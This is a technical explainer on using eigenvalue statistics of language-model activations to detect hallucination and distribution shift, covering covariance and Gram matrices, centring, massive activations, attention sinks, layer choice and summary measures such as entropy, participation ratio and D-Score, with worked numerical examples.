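# Eigenvalue statistics of neural activations as signals of model failure, and their comparison with the Marchenko–Pastur law

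## Activation spectra and the idea that they reveal failure

A neural network converts each input into long vectors of numbers before producing its output. Researchers can collect many of these vectors and use a spectrum to describe how the numbers vary together. The spectrum is a list of eigenvalues, each giving the amount of variation along one direction. Since 2024, several groups have proposed that the spectrum inside a language model changes when the model states something false or when its input is unlike the text it learned from, and they have built detectors based on that idea. Some also compare the spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law, a formula for the eigenvalues that pure noise produces.

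### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters the model as a vector, which a stack of layers then revises. The simplest kind of layer outputs f(Wh + b), where h is the vector from the layer below, W and b are weights set during training, and f is a simple nonlinear function (Ettori, 2026, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*). The transformer, the design behind today's language models, adds attention, which mixes a weighted blend of other tokens' vectors into each token's vector. In models that generate text from left to right, the blend draws only on the token itself and the ones before it, so the vector for the last word of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

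An activation, or hidden state, is the vector that one layer produces for one token. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. An answer of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning on their own. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason researchers use geometric summaries.

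### Covariance, eigenvalues and singular values

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and four tokens gave the vectors (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). When plotted, these points form a cloud that is longer along the rising diagonal than across it. Both coordinates average zero, so the variance of each is its average squared value, (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. Their covariance is the average of their product, (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5, which is positive because the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariance off it, so its rows are (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5).

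An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Multiplying this covariance matrix by (1, 1) gives (4, 4), so the rising diagonal is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so that direction has eigenvalue 1. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue is also the variance of the data along that direction. The two eigenvalues add up to 5, as do the two original variances, so the rising diagonal accounts for 80% of the total variance.

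The eigenvectors and eigenvalues can be pictured as an ellipse around the cloud. Its axes lie along the eigenvectors, and their lengths, here in the ratio 2 to 1, are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. With more than two dimensions the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, and its longest axis is the direction of greatest variance, as *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) illustrates. Finding these axes is called principal component analysis. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe it as creating new, uncorrelated variables that each capture as much variance as possible, one after another.

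If the two inner points move out to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), the eigenvalues become 4 and 4, the ellipse becomes a circle, and the variance is the same in every direction. Spectral spread, the number of directions with comparable variance, has increased, while eigenvalue dispersion, the inequality among the eigenvalues, has decreased. The two terms are easy to confuse, partly because some papers call a flat spectrum "dispersed".

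In practice, detectors often skip the covariance matrix and work from the singular values of the activation matrix itself. Agron (2026), in *Singular Value Decomposition*, introduces singular values by applying a matrix to every vector of length one, which turns a circle into an ellipse. The singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's axes. Most pairs of perpendicular vectors are no longer perpendicular after the matrix is applied, but Agron proves that at least one pair stays perpendicular and lands on the axes.

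Multiplying the activation matrix, whose rows are the four original vectors, by a direction of length one shows how far each activation extends along that direction. The sum of the squares of these distances, divided by the number of vectors, N, is the variance along that direction. So the direction that the matrix stretches most is the direction of greatest variance, and each eigenvalue λ equals σ²/N, where σ is the matching singular value. In the example, the singular values are 4 and 2, so the eigenvalues are 16/4 = 4 and 4/4 = 1. Ellis (2025) divides by N − 1 instead, a common convention in statistics that rescales every eigenvalue equally and leaves their proportions unchanged. Both formulas assume data with a mean of zero.

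### Two kinds of failure

Hallucination means output that is false or that the available evidence does not support. Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) point out in *D-Score* that even a true claim is unsupported if the model's task was to answer from particular passages and the claim does not follow from them. They put contradicted and unverifiable claims in a single category. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a narrower definition in *INSIDE*. They ask factual questions and count an answer as correct when it overlaps enough with a reference answer, so a hallucination in their experiments is in effect a wrong answer. Yeats and colleagues separate incorrect answers from underconfident, irrelevant, incoherent and incomplete ones, all of which people have called hallucinations.

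Distribution shift is a property of the input. It occurs when the texts a system receives differ from those its makers fitted it to, and a single such input is called out-of-distribution (OOD). Ettori links the two failures by arguing that networks do well on inputs that fall between their training examples but poorly on inputs beyond them, so unfamiliar input can destabilise the activations and lead to a hallucination.

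That is only a tendency, though, and each failure can occur alone. Training text contains many human misconceptions, and a model may repeat one when answering an ordinary question. Conversely, a model trained on little European law may answer a question about a directive correctly because the prompt includes the relevant article.

Prompts can also be unfamiliar to the detector but familiar to the language model, as when a detector tuned on arithmetic is applied to history questions. Yeats and colleagues found that the geometric scores they tested differed more between subjects than between correct and incorrect answers within a subject. If an experiment's false answers all come from unusual prompts and its true answers all come from ordinary ones, it cannot show whether the detector has picked up false answers or unusual prompts.

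### Why errors might change the spectrum

There are at least three hypotheses in circulation, and papers do not always keep them apart.

One hypothesis is that errors push activations toward noise. In *EigenTrack*, Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) suppose that factual text on familiar topics leaves a few dominant directions in the activations. They argue that when the model hallucinates or receives out-of-distribution (OOD) input, those directions weaken and the spectrum drifts toward that of noise. In *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, Ettori (2026) applies the same hypothesis to both hallucination and OOD input.

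Raimondi and colleagues propose instead that errors add active directions. They suggest that when a text conflicts with information inside the model, the activations carry both the asserted content and traces of counter-evidence or doubt. They prove that, in an idealised case where the added component is orthogonal to the original one and brings q sufficiently strong directions, the number of large singular values rises by at least q. The proof is sound, but whether language models form such directions is an empirical question. Raimondi and colleagues also acknowledge that the hypothesis covers only errors that leave some internal trace.

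The remaining idea is that errors make repeated answers scatter. Chen and colleagues ask a model the same question ten times and take one activation vector from each answer. If the answers agree in meaning, the ten vectors nearly coincide and most eigenvalues of their covariance are close to zero. If the model is in effect guessing, the vectors spread out and more eigenvalues become large. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) interprets the eigenvalues the same way, also using ten samples per prompt.

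These hypotheses may predict different changes. In a spectrum of 10, 1, 1, 1, 1, a drift toward noise would shrink the 10 until it was no longer distinct from the rest. An extra direction would leave the 10 unchanged and raise one of the others to, say, 8. Both changes spread the variance more evenly, so a coarse measure of spread will not distinguish them, even though noise has no strong second direction. The scatter hypothesis concerns a different matrix, with one row per answer, where the size of the eigenvalues matters as well as their proportions. If the distances between ten answers all double, every eigenvalue quadruples but the shape of the spectrum stays the same.

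The hypotheses differ more sharply on confident misconceptions. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, there is no scatter to detect, and Chen and colleagues treat such self-consistent errors as a weakness of consistency-based methods. The extra-direction hypothesis also predicts no signal if nothing inside the model contradicts the misconception. The noise hypothesis, as its proponents state it, predicts a signal even then, so it makes the strongest claim of the three and is probably the easiest to refute.

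The idea's own predictions are not always consistent, however. Ettori and colleagues report that hallucinated text concentrates variance in a few dominant directions, and also that its spectrum is flatter. The two observations may still be compatible, because the evidence for concentration is a larger sum of the leading eigenvalues, which can grow simply because total variance grows. For example, if eigenvalues of 4 and 1 become 6 and 5, the leading one is larger but its share of the variance falls from 80% to 55%, so the increase is real but "concentrates" is the wrong word for it.

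Ettori's thesis gives conflicting accounts of failure. In some passages, failing models lose their structure and collapse toward noise. In others, unfamiliar input produces correlated disturbances along a few directions, and hallucinations in models that handle both images and text come with spurious outlying eigenvalues, which are a departure from noise. A classifier trained on labelled examples will use whichever change is present, so its success alone is not evidence that failing models collapse toward noise.

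### The appeal of an internal signal

Other ways of detecting a false statement tend to require more resources. Looking up the claim requires a trustworthy reference text and a way to search it. Sampling several answers and comparing them multiplies the computation needed to generate text. Ettori sorts detectors by the access they need. Black-box methods use only the text, grey-box methods also use the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, and white-box methods use activations or attention. The hope for white-box methods is that activations contain signs of failure that never appear in the text or appear there too late.

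Spectral detectors can also need little computation. The method of Raimondi and colleagues takes a single forward pass, or one run of the text through the layers, and a calculation on the resulting matrix. Ettori and colleagues compute their spectra while the model is still writing, so an alarm could stop a bad answer before it is complete. Neither method needs a reference text when it is in use. The scatter approach doesn't need one either, but it takes more computation because it has to generate several answers to every question.

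A detector that needs no reference text can still need labels. Raimondi and colleagues say that a working detector's layer and thresholds should be chosen on separate calibration data, and Ettori and colleagues train a classifier on examples already marked as factual or hallucinated. Companies that sell access to closed models generally do not provide activations, so only the developer could run such a detector on those models.

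### How researchers score a detector

Most of this work reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots failures caught against false alarms. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure.

Suppose a detector gives three false answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three true answers the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a false answer with a true one. The 0.9 is higher than all three true answers' scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two of them. The false answer therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

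AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it also does not reflect how common failures are. If 100 of 10,000 answers are false, an alarm that catches 80% of the false ones and goes off for 10% of the rest will sound 1,070 times, and 990 of those alarms will be mistaken. In medical research, *Calibrating multiplex serology for Helicobacter pylori* also warns that AUROC can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other.

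Values below 0.5 mean that the score moves in the opposite direction from the one its designers expected. Yeats and colleagues tested a spectral score that is supposed to rise with hallucination. On arithmetic questions, it reached 0.92 for badly wrong answers. For incoherent answers, which repeated the response several times with conflicting numbers, it was 0.00 because every incoherent answer scored lower than every sound one.

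## Building the activation matrix

The spectrum for the same model and answer can vary greatly depending on which activations are stacked, which layer they come from, and how they are processed before the eigenvalues are computed. Papers often describe these choices only briefly, although a single extra row can change the spectrum almost completely.

### What to stack

The most direct choice is one row for each token of a single text. D-Score, the method of Raimondi and colleagues, builds its matrix this way, as does the earlier detector LLM-Check. The eigenvalues then show how varied that text's token vectors are. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) calls the entropy of this spectrum "prompt entropy" and interprets a low value as redundancy among the tokens.

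A sliding window holds only the most recent tokens, so each new token replaces the oldest. EigenTrack, the detector by Ettori and colleagues, uses a sliding window to track how the spread changes while the model is generating text.

INSIDE, from Chen and colleagues, uses a matrix with one row for each sampled answer, so its eigenvalues measure disagreement between answers. Ten identical answers show no disagreement, but a matrix of the token vectors from any one of them can still have many nonzero eigenvalues, because those vectors differ.

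Researchers can also stack activations from many different inputs. Skean and colleagues average the token vectors of each prompt and stack the averages. The entropy of that matrix reflects how distinctly the model separates the prompts. Because the entropy describes the whole collection, it cannot identify an individual bad answer. But researchers can use such a matrix to describe familiar inputs and then measure how far a new one departs from them.

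### Why most of the eigenvalues are zero

Suppose an answer has 30 tokens and each token's activation has 4,096 numbers. The covariance matrix has 4,096 eigenvalues, but at most 30 of them can be nonzero, because 30 vectors span at most 30 dimensions. Centring, which means subtracting the average row from every row, lowers the limit to 29, because the centred rows add up to zero and any 29 of them determine the last one.

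The maximum number of active directions depends only on the number of rows, not on whether the answers are true. A 300-token answer can have ten times as many as a 30-token answer, and ten sampled answers, with one row each, can have at most nine after centring. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that text length limits the range of their score and suggest calibrating it separately for different lengths.

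Having only 30 tokens also makes the eigenvalues easier to compute. Let H be the activation matrix, with one row per token and 4,096 columns. The Gram matrix HHᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of rows, so it is only 30 by 30. If u is an eigenvector of HHᵀ with nonzero eigenvalue λ, multiplying both sides of HHᵀu = λu by Hᵀ gives HᵀH(Hᵀu) = λ(Hᵀu), so Hᵀu is an eigenvector of the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix HᵀH with the same eigenvalue. The same argument works in reverse, so the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues.

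For example, if H has rows (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1), each row has an inner product of 9 with itself and 8 with the other. The Gram matrix HHᵀ therefore has rows (9, 8) and (8, 9), and its eigenvalues are 17 and 1. The 3 by 3 matrix HᵀH has the same two eigenvalues and a third equal to 0. Dividing the eigenvalues of HᵀH by the number of rows, N, gives those of the covariance matrix if the rows were centred first.

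Raimondi and colleagues also describe a method that takes less computation when only the largest eigenvalues matter. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by Hᵀ and H until the vector converges to the leading direction, then repeats the process at right angles to the directions already found. The table gives the approximate number of multiplications for activations of d = 4,096 numbers, ignoring constant factors.

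| Route | Cost | 30 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance matrix, all eigenvalues | Nd² + d³ | 69 billion | 136 billion |
| Gram matrix, all eigenvalues | dN² + N³ | 3.7 million | 130 billion |
| Five largest eigenvalues, 20 iterations each | 100dN | 12 million | 1.6 billion |

The Gram matrix is the better choice for short texts, but its advantage disappears as the number of tokens approaches the number of dimensions. The partial method is worth using only for long texts.

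The Gram route can lose small eigenvalues because it squares the singular values of H. If the largest singular value is 10,000 times the smallest, the largest eigenvalue is 100 million times the smallest, and 32-bit arithmetic has only about seven significant digits. Using 64-bit arithmetic or computing the singular values of H directly avoids this.

### Centring and scaling

Without centring, HᵀH/N is the covariance matrix plus μμᵀ, where μ is the average row, so its largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of μ, however little the rows vary. In the earlier example, the covariance of the four points has eigenvalue 4 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling one. Moving all four points by (3, −3) leaves the covariance unchanged, but the uncentred eigenvalues are now 19 and 4, and the leading direction is the falling diagonal, along which the points vary least.

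Sources differ on whether to centre the matrix. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, subtract the average token before taking singular values. Raimondi and colleagues leave their matrix uncentred and list a centred version as future work. The textbook account in Ettori's thesis centres the data before computing the covariance, but the formula in the EigenTrack paper is HᵀH/N with no mean subtracted.

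Centring subtracts the average vector across tokens, whereas layer normalisation subtracts the average of the numbers within each token's vector. Ettori and colleagues confuse these two averages when they argue that activations already have a mean close to zero because models apply layer normalisation. If every token had the vector (5, −5), the numbers in each vector would average zero, but the mean vector would still be (5, −5).

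Llama models do not subtract even the first kind of average. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models use RMSNorm, which rescales each vector to a fixed length. They apply it only to the copy of the vector that enters each block of computation, so the running vector that passes from layer to layer stays unnormalised.

Scaling every activation equally is less of a problem, since the eigenvalues keep their proportions. Standardising can change those proportions, because it divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation across the rows. This stops coordinates with large values from dominating, but it also magnifies coordinates that hardly vary, and 30 tokens give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) standardises the activations and then repeats the analysis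 without standardising, which seems like good practice.

Dividing each token's vector by its own length makes every token contribute equally to the sum of the eigenvalues, and the entries of the Gram matrix become the cosines of the angles between token vectors. This discards any information in the lengths, but it also removes the outsized influence of tokens with very long vectors, which matters a great deal.

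### Massive activations and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few numbers inside these models are far larger than the rest. They use "activation" for a single number, so a massive activation is one coordinate of one token's vector. For a short sentence in Llama 2 7B, the four largest values in a middle layer were about 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. The other sizes they list imply that these four, out of roughly 40,000 numbers, account for more than 95% of the sum of squares, and therefore of the sum of the uncentred eigenvalues.

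The large values always appeared in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In some other models they also appear at words such as "and" and "of". The model's performance depends on these values, but they act like constants and seem to carry almost no information about the particular text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them with their averages over many texts, the model's mean accuracy on five tasks was 68.94%, compared with 68.95% originally. Setting them to zero cut accuracy to 36.75%.

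Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that one token with a very large activation vector can dominate an uncentred spectrum. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The leading eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is at least M, because the first token alone contributes that much along its own direction. Any alignment between the other tokens and the first raises this bound. The eigenvalues sum to M + R, so the leading direction's share of the total is at least M/(M + R).

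If the first of 30 token vectors is 100 times as long as each of the others, it contributes 10,000/10,029, or 99.7%, of the total squared length, and the largest eigenvalue accounts for at least that share. Spectral entropy, which is zero when one direction accounts for the whole total, can then be at most about 0.04 bits, whatever directions the other 29 vectors point in. Without the first token, it can be as high as 4.86 bits. Centring barely helps, because it removes only a thirtieth of the first token's contribution. Dividing each vector by its length reduces that token's share of the total from 99.7% to 3.3%.

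Real models show the same pattern. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 mathematics problems through six models and found that entropy dropped below 0.5 bits at the layers where the length of the first token's activation vector rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities had an average correlation of −0.9. Code and prose gave similar results.

They also tested the cause directly by deleting the contribution that makes the first token's activation grow in Llama 3 8B. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The units are a little unclear because some of their plots label the same quantity "normalised entropy". If the values are in bits, 0.5 still means fewer than two active directions. Either way, the intervention is strong evidence that the first token's growth causes most of the collapse in that model.

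Deleting that contribution also removed the model's attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Kim and colleagues explain that a token's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight must go to some token even when no earlier one is relevant. They examined the output of the attention step, not the running vector, and found that the output's leading eigenvector often aligned with the attention that sinks receive.

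Some newer models, including Qwen3-Next, use a gate that multiplies each number in the attention output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. Earlier work found that such a gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Kim and colleagues found that it also increased the number of active directions in the attention output. A threshold tuned on a model without gates may therefore be wrong for one with them.

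The spectrum also contains other information. Yang and Song compared prompts at the same layer of the same model and tried to predict whether a sink would form in the next layer. Adding spectral summaries to measurements of current attention raised average precision, a ranking score whose maximum is 1, from 0.857 to 0.913. Simple measures of extreme values did not account for the gain. In Qwen3, 10 prompts formed sinks at layer 3 and 40 formed them at layer 7, but extreme values jumped at layer 6 in both groups.

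That result poses another problem for hallucination detectors. If the spectrum varies with when a sink forms, two sets of prompts can have different spectra because their sinks form at different times, even if that timing is unrelated to truth.

It is usually sensible to compute the spectrum both with and without the first token and any other tokens whose activation vectors are extremely long. A matrix of answer tokens alone usually leaves out the first token, which belongs to the prompt, but may still include punctuation with massive activations. If a sliding window starts in the prompt, the leading eigenvalue can fall abruptly when the window moves past the first token.

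### Choosing and combining layers

Massive activations occupy a predictable range of layers. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, Llama 2 7B adds them in layer 2 and cancels them in layer 31 of 32, while Qwen3 8B adds them in layer 7 and cancels them in its last two layers. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also place the onset at layer 7 in the smaller Qwen3-4B. They find that the first token's vector keeps nearly the same direction across later layers and different inputs. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the onset to a single coordinate whose position is fixed for each model.

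These layers also have some of the most useful content. Skean and colleagues tested every layer on 32 tasks such as classification and clustering, and the best layer, often near the middle, beat the last one by 2% to 16% on average. They also found a "compression valley", a dip in entropy in the middle layers of models that generate text from left to right. So a researcher who picks a middle layer for its content may get a spectrum that mostly reflects the first token.

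Entropy from different layers is not comparable without some correction, because a change of layer could easily look like an effect of the text. In *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B starts high, drops sharply and then climbs to a peak around layer 27. In Qwen3-4B, the later peak is at layer 28.

Raimondi and colleagues report the best-performing layer for each model. This probably makes the scores somewhat optimistic, because the best of 32 noisy results tends to be partly lucky. But many neighbouring layers and settings performed similarly in Llama 3 8B on one dataset, so luck is unlikely to explain the scores entirely.

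Ettori and colleagues join the vectors from several layers end to end instead of choosing a single layer. They found the final layers most predictive on their own, but adding earlier layers made the results more stable across prompts. Joining eight layers of 4,096 numbers gives rows of 32,768 numbers. The computation grows in proportion, but the number of nonzero eigenvalues still cannot exceed the number of rows.

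The inner product of two joined vectors is the sum of the inner products in each layer, so the Gram matrix of the joined layers is the sum of the separate Gram matrices. A layer with much larger activations than the others will therefore dominate the sum. Rescaling each layer to the same total variance before joining them would give the layers equal weight, though it would not remove a token with giant activations within a layer.

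### What to record

Someone who wants to reproduce a spectrum needs the following:

1. The exact model version, its numerical precision, and the full input, including any start token or chat formatting. Qwen3-4B has no special start token, but its first token still becomes enormous.
2. Which activations became rows, and how many. For a token matrix, this means stating whether the prompt and punctuation are in it. For sampled answers, it means the sampling settings and which token stands for each answer.
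3. The layer, whether the count starts at zero or one, and the point within the layer: the running vector, the attention output or the feed-forward output, before or after normalisation.
4. Every operation on the numbers, in order. Dividing tokens by their lengths and then centring gives a different result from doing it the other way round.
5. The method for finding eigenvalues, its precision, and the divisor. Kim and colleagues divide by the number of dimensions where a covariance matrix would have the number of rows.
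6. The eigenvalues themselves and the length of every row before any rescaling. As a check, the uncentred eigenvalues of HHᵀ should add up to the sum of the squared lengths of the rows in H.

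## Summarising the eigenvalues in a few numbers

A detector has to reduce the spectrum to one or a few scores. Raimondi and colleagues use a single count, while Ettori and colleagues pass 22 numbers for each window of tokens to a classifier. Most of these summaries are meant to measure how evenly variance is spread across directions. But they weight large and small eigenvalues differently, and one can rise while another falls on the same text.

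Two invented spectra serve as examples. Spectrum A is (8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and spectrum B is (3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1). Both add up to 10, but the leading direction has 80% of the variance in A and 30% in B. In the table, p is the number of eigenvalues, λ̄ is their average, λ₁ is the largest, λ₂ is the next largest, and wᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ is each eigenvalue's share of the total.

| Summary | Formula | A | B | If every activation doubles |
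|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue variance | Σ(λᵢ − λ̄)²/p | 9 | 0.5 | 16 times larger |
| Relative variance | variance/λ̄² | 2.25 | 0.125 | unchanged |
| Participation ratio | (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² | 1.54 | 4.44 | unchanged |
| Spectral entropy | −Σwᵢ ln wᵢ | 0.78 | 1.54 | unchanged |
| Effective rank | exp(entropy) | 2.18 | 4.69 | unchanged |
| Stable rank | Σλᵢ/λ₁ | 1.25 | 3.33 | unchanged |
| Mean log eigenvalue | Σ ln λᵢ/p | −0.14 | 0.62 | 1.39 higher |
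| Leading gap | λ₁/λ₂ | 16 | 1.2 | unchanged |
| Count near the largest | number of λᵢ ≥ λ₁/4 | 1 | 5 | unchanged |

Doubling every activation multiplies each eigenvalue by four. Doing this to A raises its mean log eigenvalue from −0.14 to 1.25, well above B's 0.62, although A is as lopsided as before. Doing it to B instead raises its eigenvalue variance from 0.5 to 8, close to A's 9. These two summaries therefore depend on both the size of the activations and the shape of the spectrum, while the other seven depend only on shape. The gap also depends on size if it is defined as the difference λ₁ − λ₂ instead of a ratio.

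### The two meanings of "dispersion"

Ledoit and Wolf (2002), in *Some hypothesis tests for the covariance matrix when the dimension is large*, use "dispersion" for the variance of the eigenvalues. In that sense, spectrum A is more dispersed because its eigenvalues lie further apart. Biologists who study how bodily traits vary together use the word the same way. *Revisiting the Palimpsest* explains that a wider spread of eigenvalues typically means more variance is concentrated in fewer leading directions.

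Ettori and colleagues use the word in the opposite sense when they call the spectra of hallucinated text "flatter and more dispersed" and link this to higher entropy. They mean that the variance, as in B, is spread over many directions. Yeats and colleagues similarly call activations "diffuse" when they have a high entropy or a high mean log eigenvalue.

Both usages are reasonable, but a claim that hallucination "increases dispersion" is unclear without a formula. Readers can quickly check which usage a score follows by computing it for A and B and seeing which is higher. In this report's terms, A has high eigenvalue dispersion and B has high spectral spread.

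### Relative variance and participation ratio

The variance of the eigenvalues equals the average of their squares minus the square of their average, or Σλᵢ²/p − λ̄². Dividing by λ̄² gives the relative variance, v:

v = Σλᵢ²/(pλ̄²) − 1

Since λ̄ = Σλᵢ/p, the first term equals pΣλᵢ²/(Σλᵢ)², which is p divided by the participation ratio, PR. So v = p/PR − 1, and rearranging gives

PR = p/(1 + v)

For A this is 5/3.25 = 1.54, and for B it is 5/1.125 = 4.44. When p is fixed, the two summaries carry the same information, and one rises whenever the other falls. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) describes the formula as the rank with a penalty for uneven eigenvalues. It calls the result "effective rank", but most papers in this literature use that name for the entropy version.

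The participation ratio is a soft count of directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that it equals D when D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. If one of the zero eigenvalues became slightly positive, the rank would rise by one but the participation ratio would barely change. They also cite earlier work in which the leading directions, up to the number given by the participation ratio, typically explained 70–80% of the variance.

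Adding zero eigenvalues changes the relative variance but not the participation ratio. If A's five eigenvalues came from activations with 4,096 numbers, the full covariance matrix would have another 4,091 zero eigenvalues. The participation ratio would still be 1.54, but the relative variance would rise from 2.25 to about 2,661, so a relative variance is hard to interpret unless the paper gives p.

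Biologists often avoid most of this problem by dividing the relative variance by its largest possible value, p − 1. The resulting index, called the relative eigenvalue variance or V_rel, lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.56 for A and 0.03 for B.

### Entropy and effective rank

Spectral entropy treats the shares wᵢ as probabilities. It ranges from zero, when one direction has all the variance, to ln p, when all the eigenvalues are equal. Taking the exponential turns it into a number of directions. The table gives entropies in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

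Effective rank is never smaller than the participation ratio. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives this from Jensen's inequality and notes that the two are equal when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. They can differ a lot when there is a long tail of small eigenvalues. Suppose A kept its leading eigenvalue of 8 but divided the remaining variance among 400 directions instead of four. The participation ratio would rise only from 1.54 to 1.56, but effective rank would rise from 2.18 to 5.47. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which uses both measures to compare the variety of texts, warns that they can disagree when the tail is heavy.

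Stable rank gives small eigenvalues even less weight, while ordinary rank counts every nonzero eigenvalue equally. So for any spectrum, stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ effective rank ≤ rank. In A, the four values are 1.25, 1.54, 2.18 and 5. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) describes a family of such counts in which lowering an adjustable setting gives small values more weight.

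The same paper shows that the original effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, uses shares of the singular values rather than the eigenvalues. A's singular values are proportional to the square roots of its eigenvalues, so the leading one has half the total and each of the others has an eighth. A's effective rank is then exactly 4, compared with 2.18 from the eigenvalues. B's is 4.91 instead of 4.69, so the two spectra look much more alike. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) cites Roy and Vetterli for the effective rank that it tests as a hallucination score, whereas Ettori and colleagues compute entropy from eigenvalues. Numbers from the two conventions are not comparable.

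### Summaries tied to the largest eigenvalue

The leading gap, stable rank and D-Score all use the largest eigenvalue as a reference. The gap depends only on the two largest eigenvalues, so (8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (8, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) both have a gap of 16.

D-Score counts the singular values that are at least 1/τ of the largest, where τ is a tolerance chosen in advance. Eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so this is the same as counting eigenvalues of at least λ₁/τ². The introduction to the D-Score paper reverses the inequality, but the formal definition is correct. With τ = 2, the cutoff is a quarter of the largest eigenvalue, and the count is 1 for A and 5 for B.

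A count can jump when an eigenvalue crosses the cutoff. With τ = 4, A's cutoff is 8/16 = 0.5, so all five eigenvalues qualify. If the four small ones shrank to 0.49, the count would fall from 5 to 1, although the other summaries would barely change. Stable rank changes smoothly, and Raimondi and colleagues prove that the count D is at most τ² times the stable rank. Each counted eigenvalue is at least λ₁/τ², so their sum is at least Dλ₁/τ², and this sum cannot exceed the total of all the eigenvalues. The bound is loose. For A with τ = 4, it is 20, although A has only five eigenvalues.

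One unusually long token vector can distort all three measures. If B's largest eigenvalue grew from 3 to 30 while the rest stayed the same, the count at τ = 2 would fall from 5 to 1, the stable rank from 3.33 to 1.23, and the effective rank from 4.69 to 2.09. But the mean log eigenvalue would rise from 0.62 to 1.08, because it increases whenever any eigenvalue does. The massive activations described earlier can therefore make a text look concentrated by one measure and diffuse by another.

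### Mean log eigenvalue

The hidden score in LLM-Check is the mean log eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of token vectors. The product of a matrix's eigenvalues is its determinant, so the score is the log determinant divided by the number of tokens. The determinant of a Gram matrix is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the token vectors. The box is large when the vectors are long and point in different directions, and nearly flat when one vector is close to a linear combination of the others.

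This makes the score very sensitive to the smallest eigenvalues. If B's last eigenvalue shrank from 1 to 0.001, the mean log eigenvalue would drop from 0.62 to −0.76, and at 0.000001 it would be −2.14. The participation ratio would be 3.77 in both cases. Eigenvalues that small may be little more than rounding error, and a single zero makes the mean log eigenvalue minus infinity. A common remedy, which Chen and colleagues use in INSIDE, is to add a small constant to every eigenvalue. When many eigenvalues are close to zero, that constant largely determines the score.

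The effect of activation size is easier to remove. Subtracting the mean of the log eigenvalues from the log of the mean eigenvalue gives a measure of inequality that stays the same if the activations double. This measure is zero when all the eigenvalues are equal, and it is 0.83 for A and 0.07 for B.

### The effect of adding tokens

The effect of extra tokens depends on what they add. If someone repeated every row of an activation matrix exactly, the covariance matrix HᵀH/N would stay the same, and so would the participation ratio, entropy, effective rank, stable rank, gap and count. The Gram matrix would have twice as many eigenvalues, half of them zero, so its mean log eigenvalue would be undefined. Its relative variance would rise from 2.25 to 5.5 for A because p would double.

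When text repeats inside a language model, the repeated tokens' activations are near copies, not exact ones, because the later tokens have a different context. Suppose that repeating B's text roughly doubled its five Gram eigenvalues and added five more of 0.02 each. Effective rank would rise slightly, from 4.69 to 4.84, while the mean log eigenvalue would fall from 0.62 to −1.30. This probably explains why the incoherent arithmetic answers studied by Yeats and colleagues almost always had higher entropy than sound ones but always had lower hidden scores.

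Tokens that add new directions tend to raise all the direction counts. Part of that rise may come from sampling alone, as the next calculation shows.

### Unequal eigenvalues from pure noise

If activations are pure noise with the same variance in every direction (a spherical distribution), all the eigenvalues of their true covariance matrix are equal. The eigenvalues computed from a finite sample are still unequal, because some directions vary more than others by chance. A detector could wrongly register this inequality as structure.

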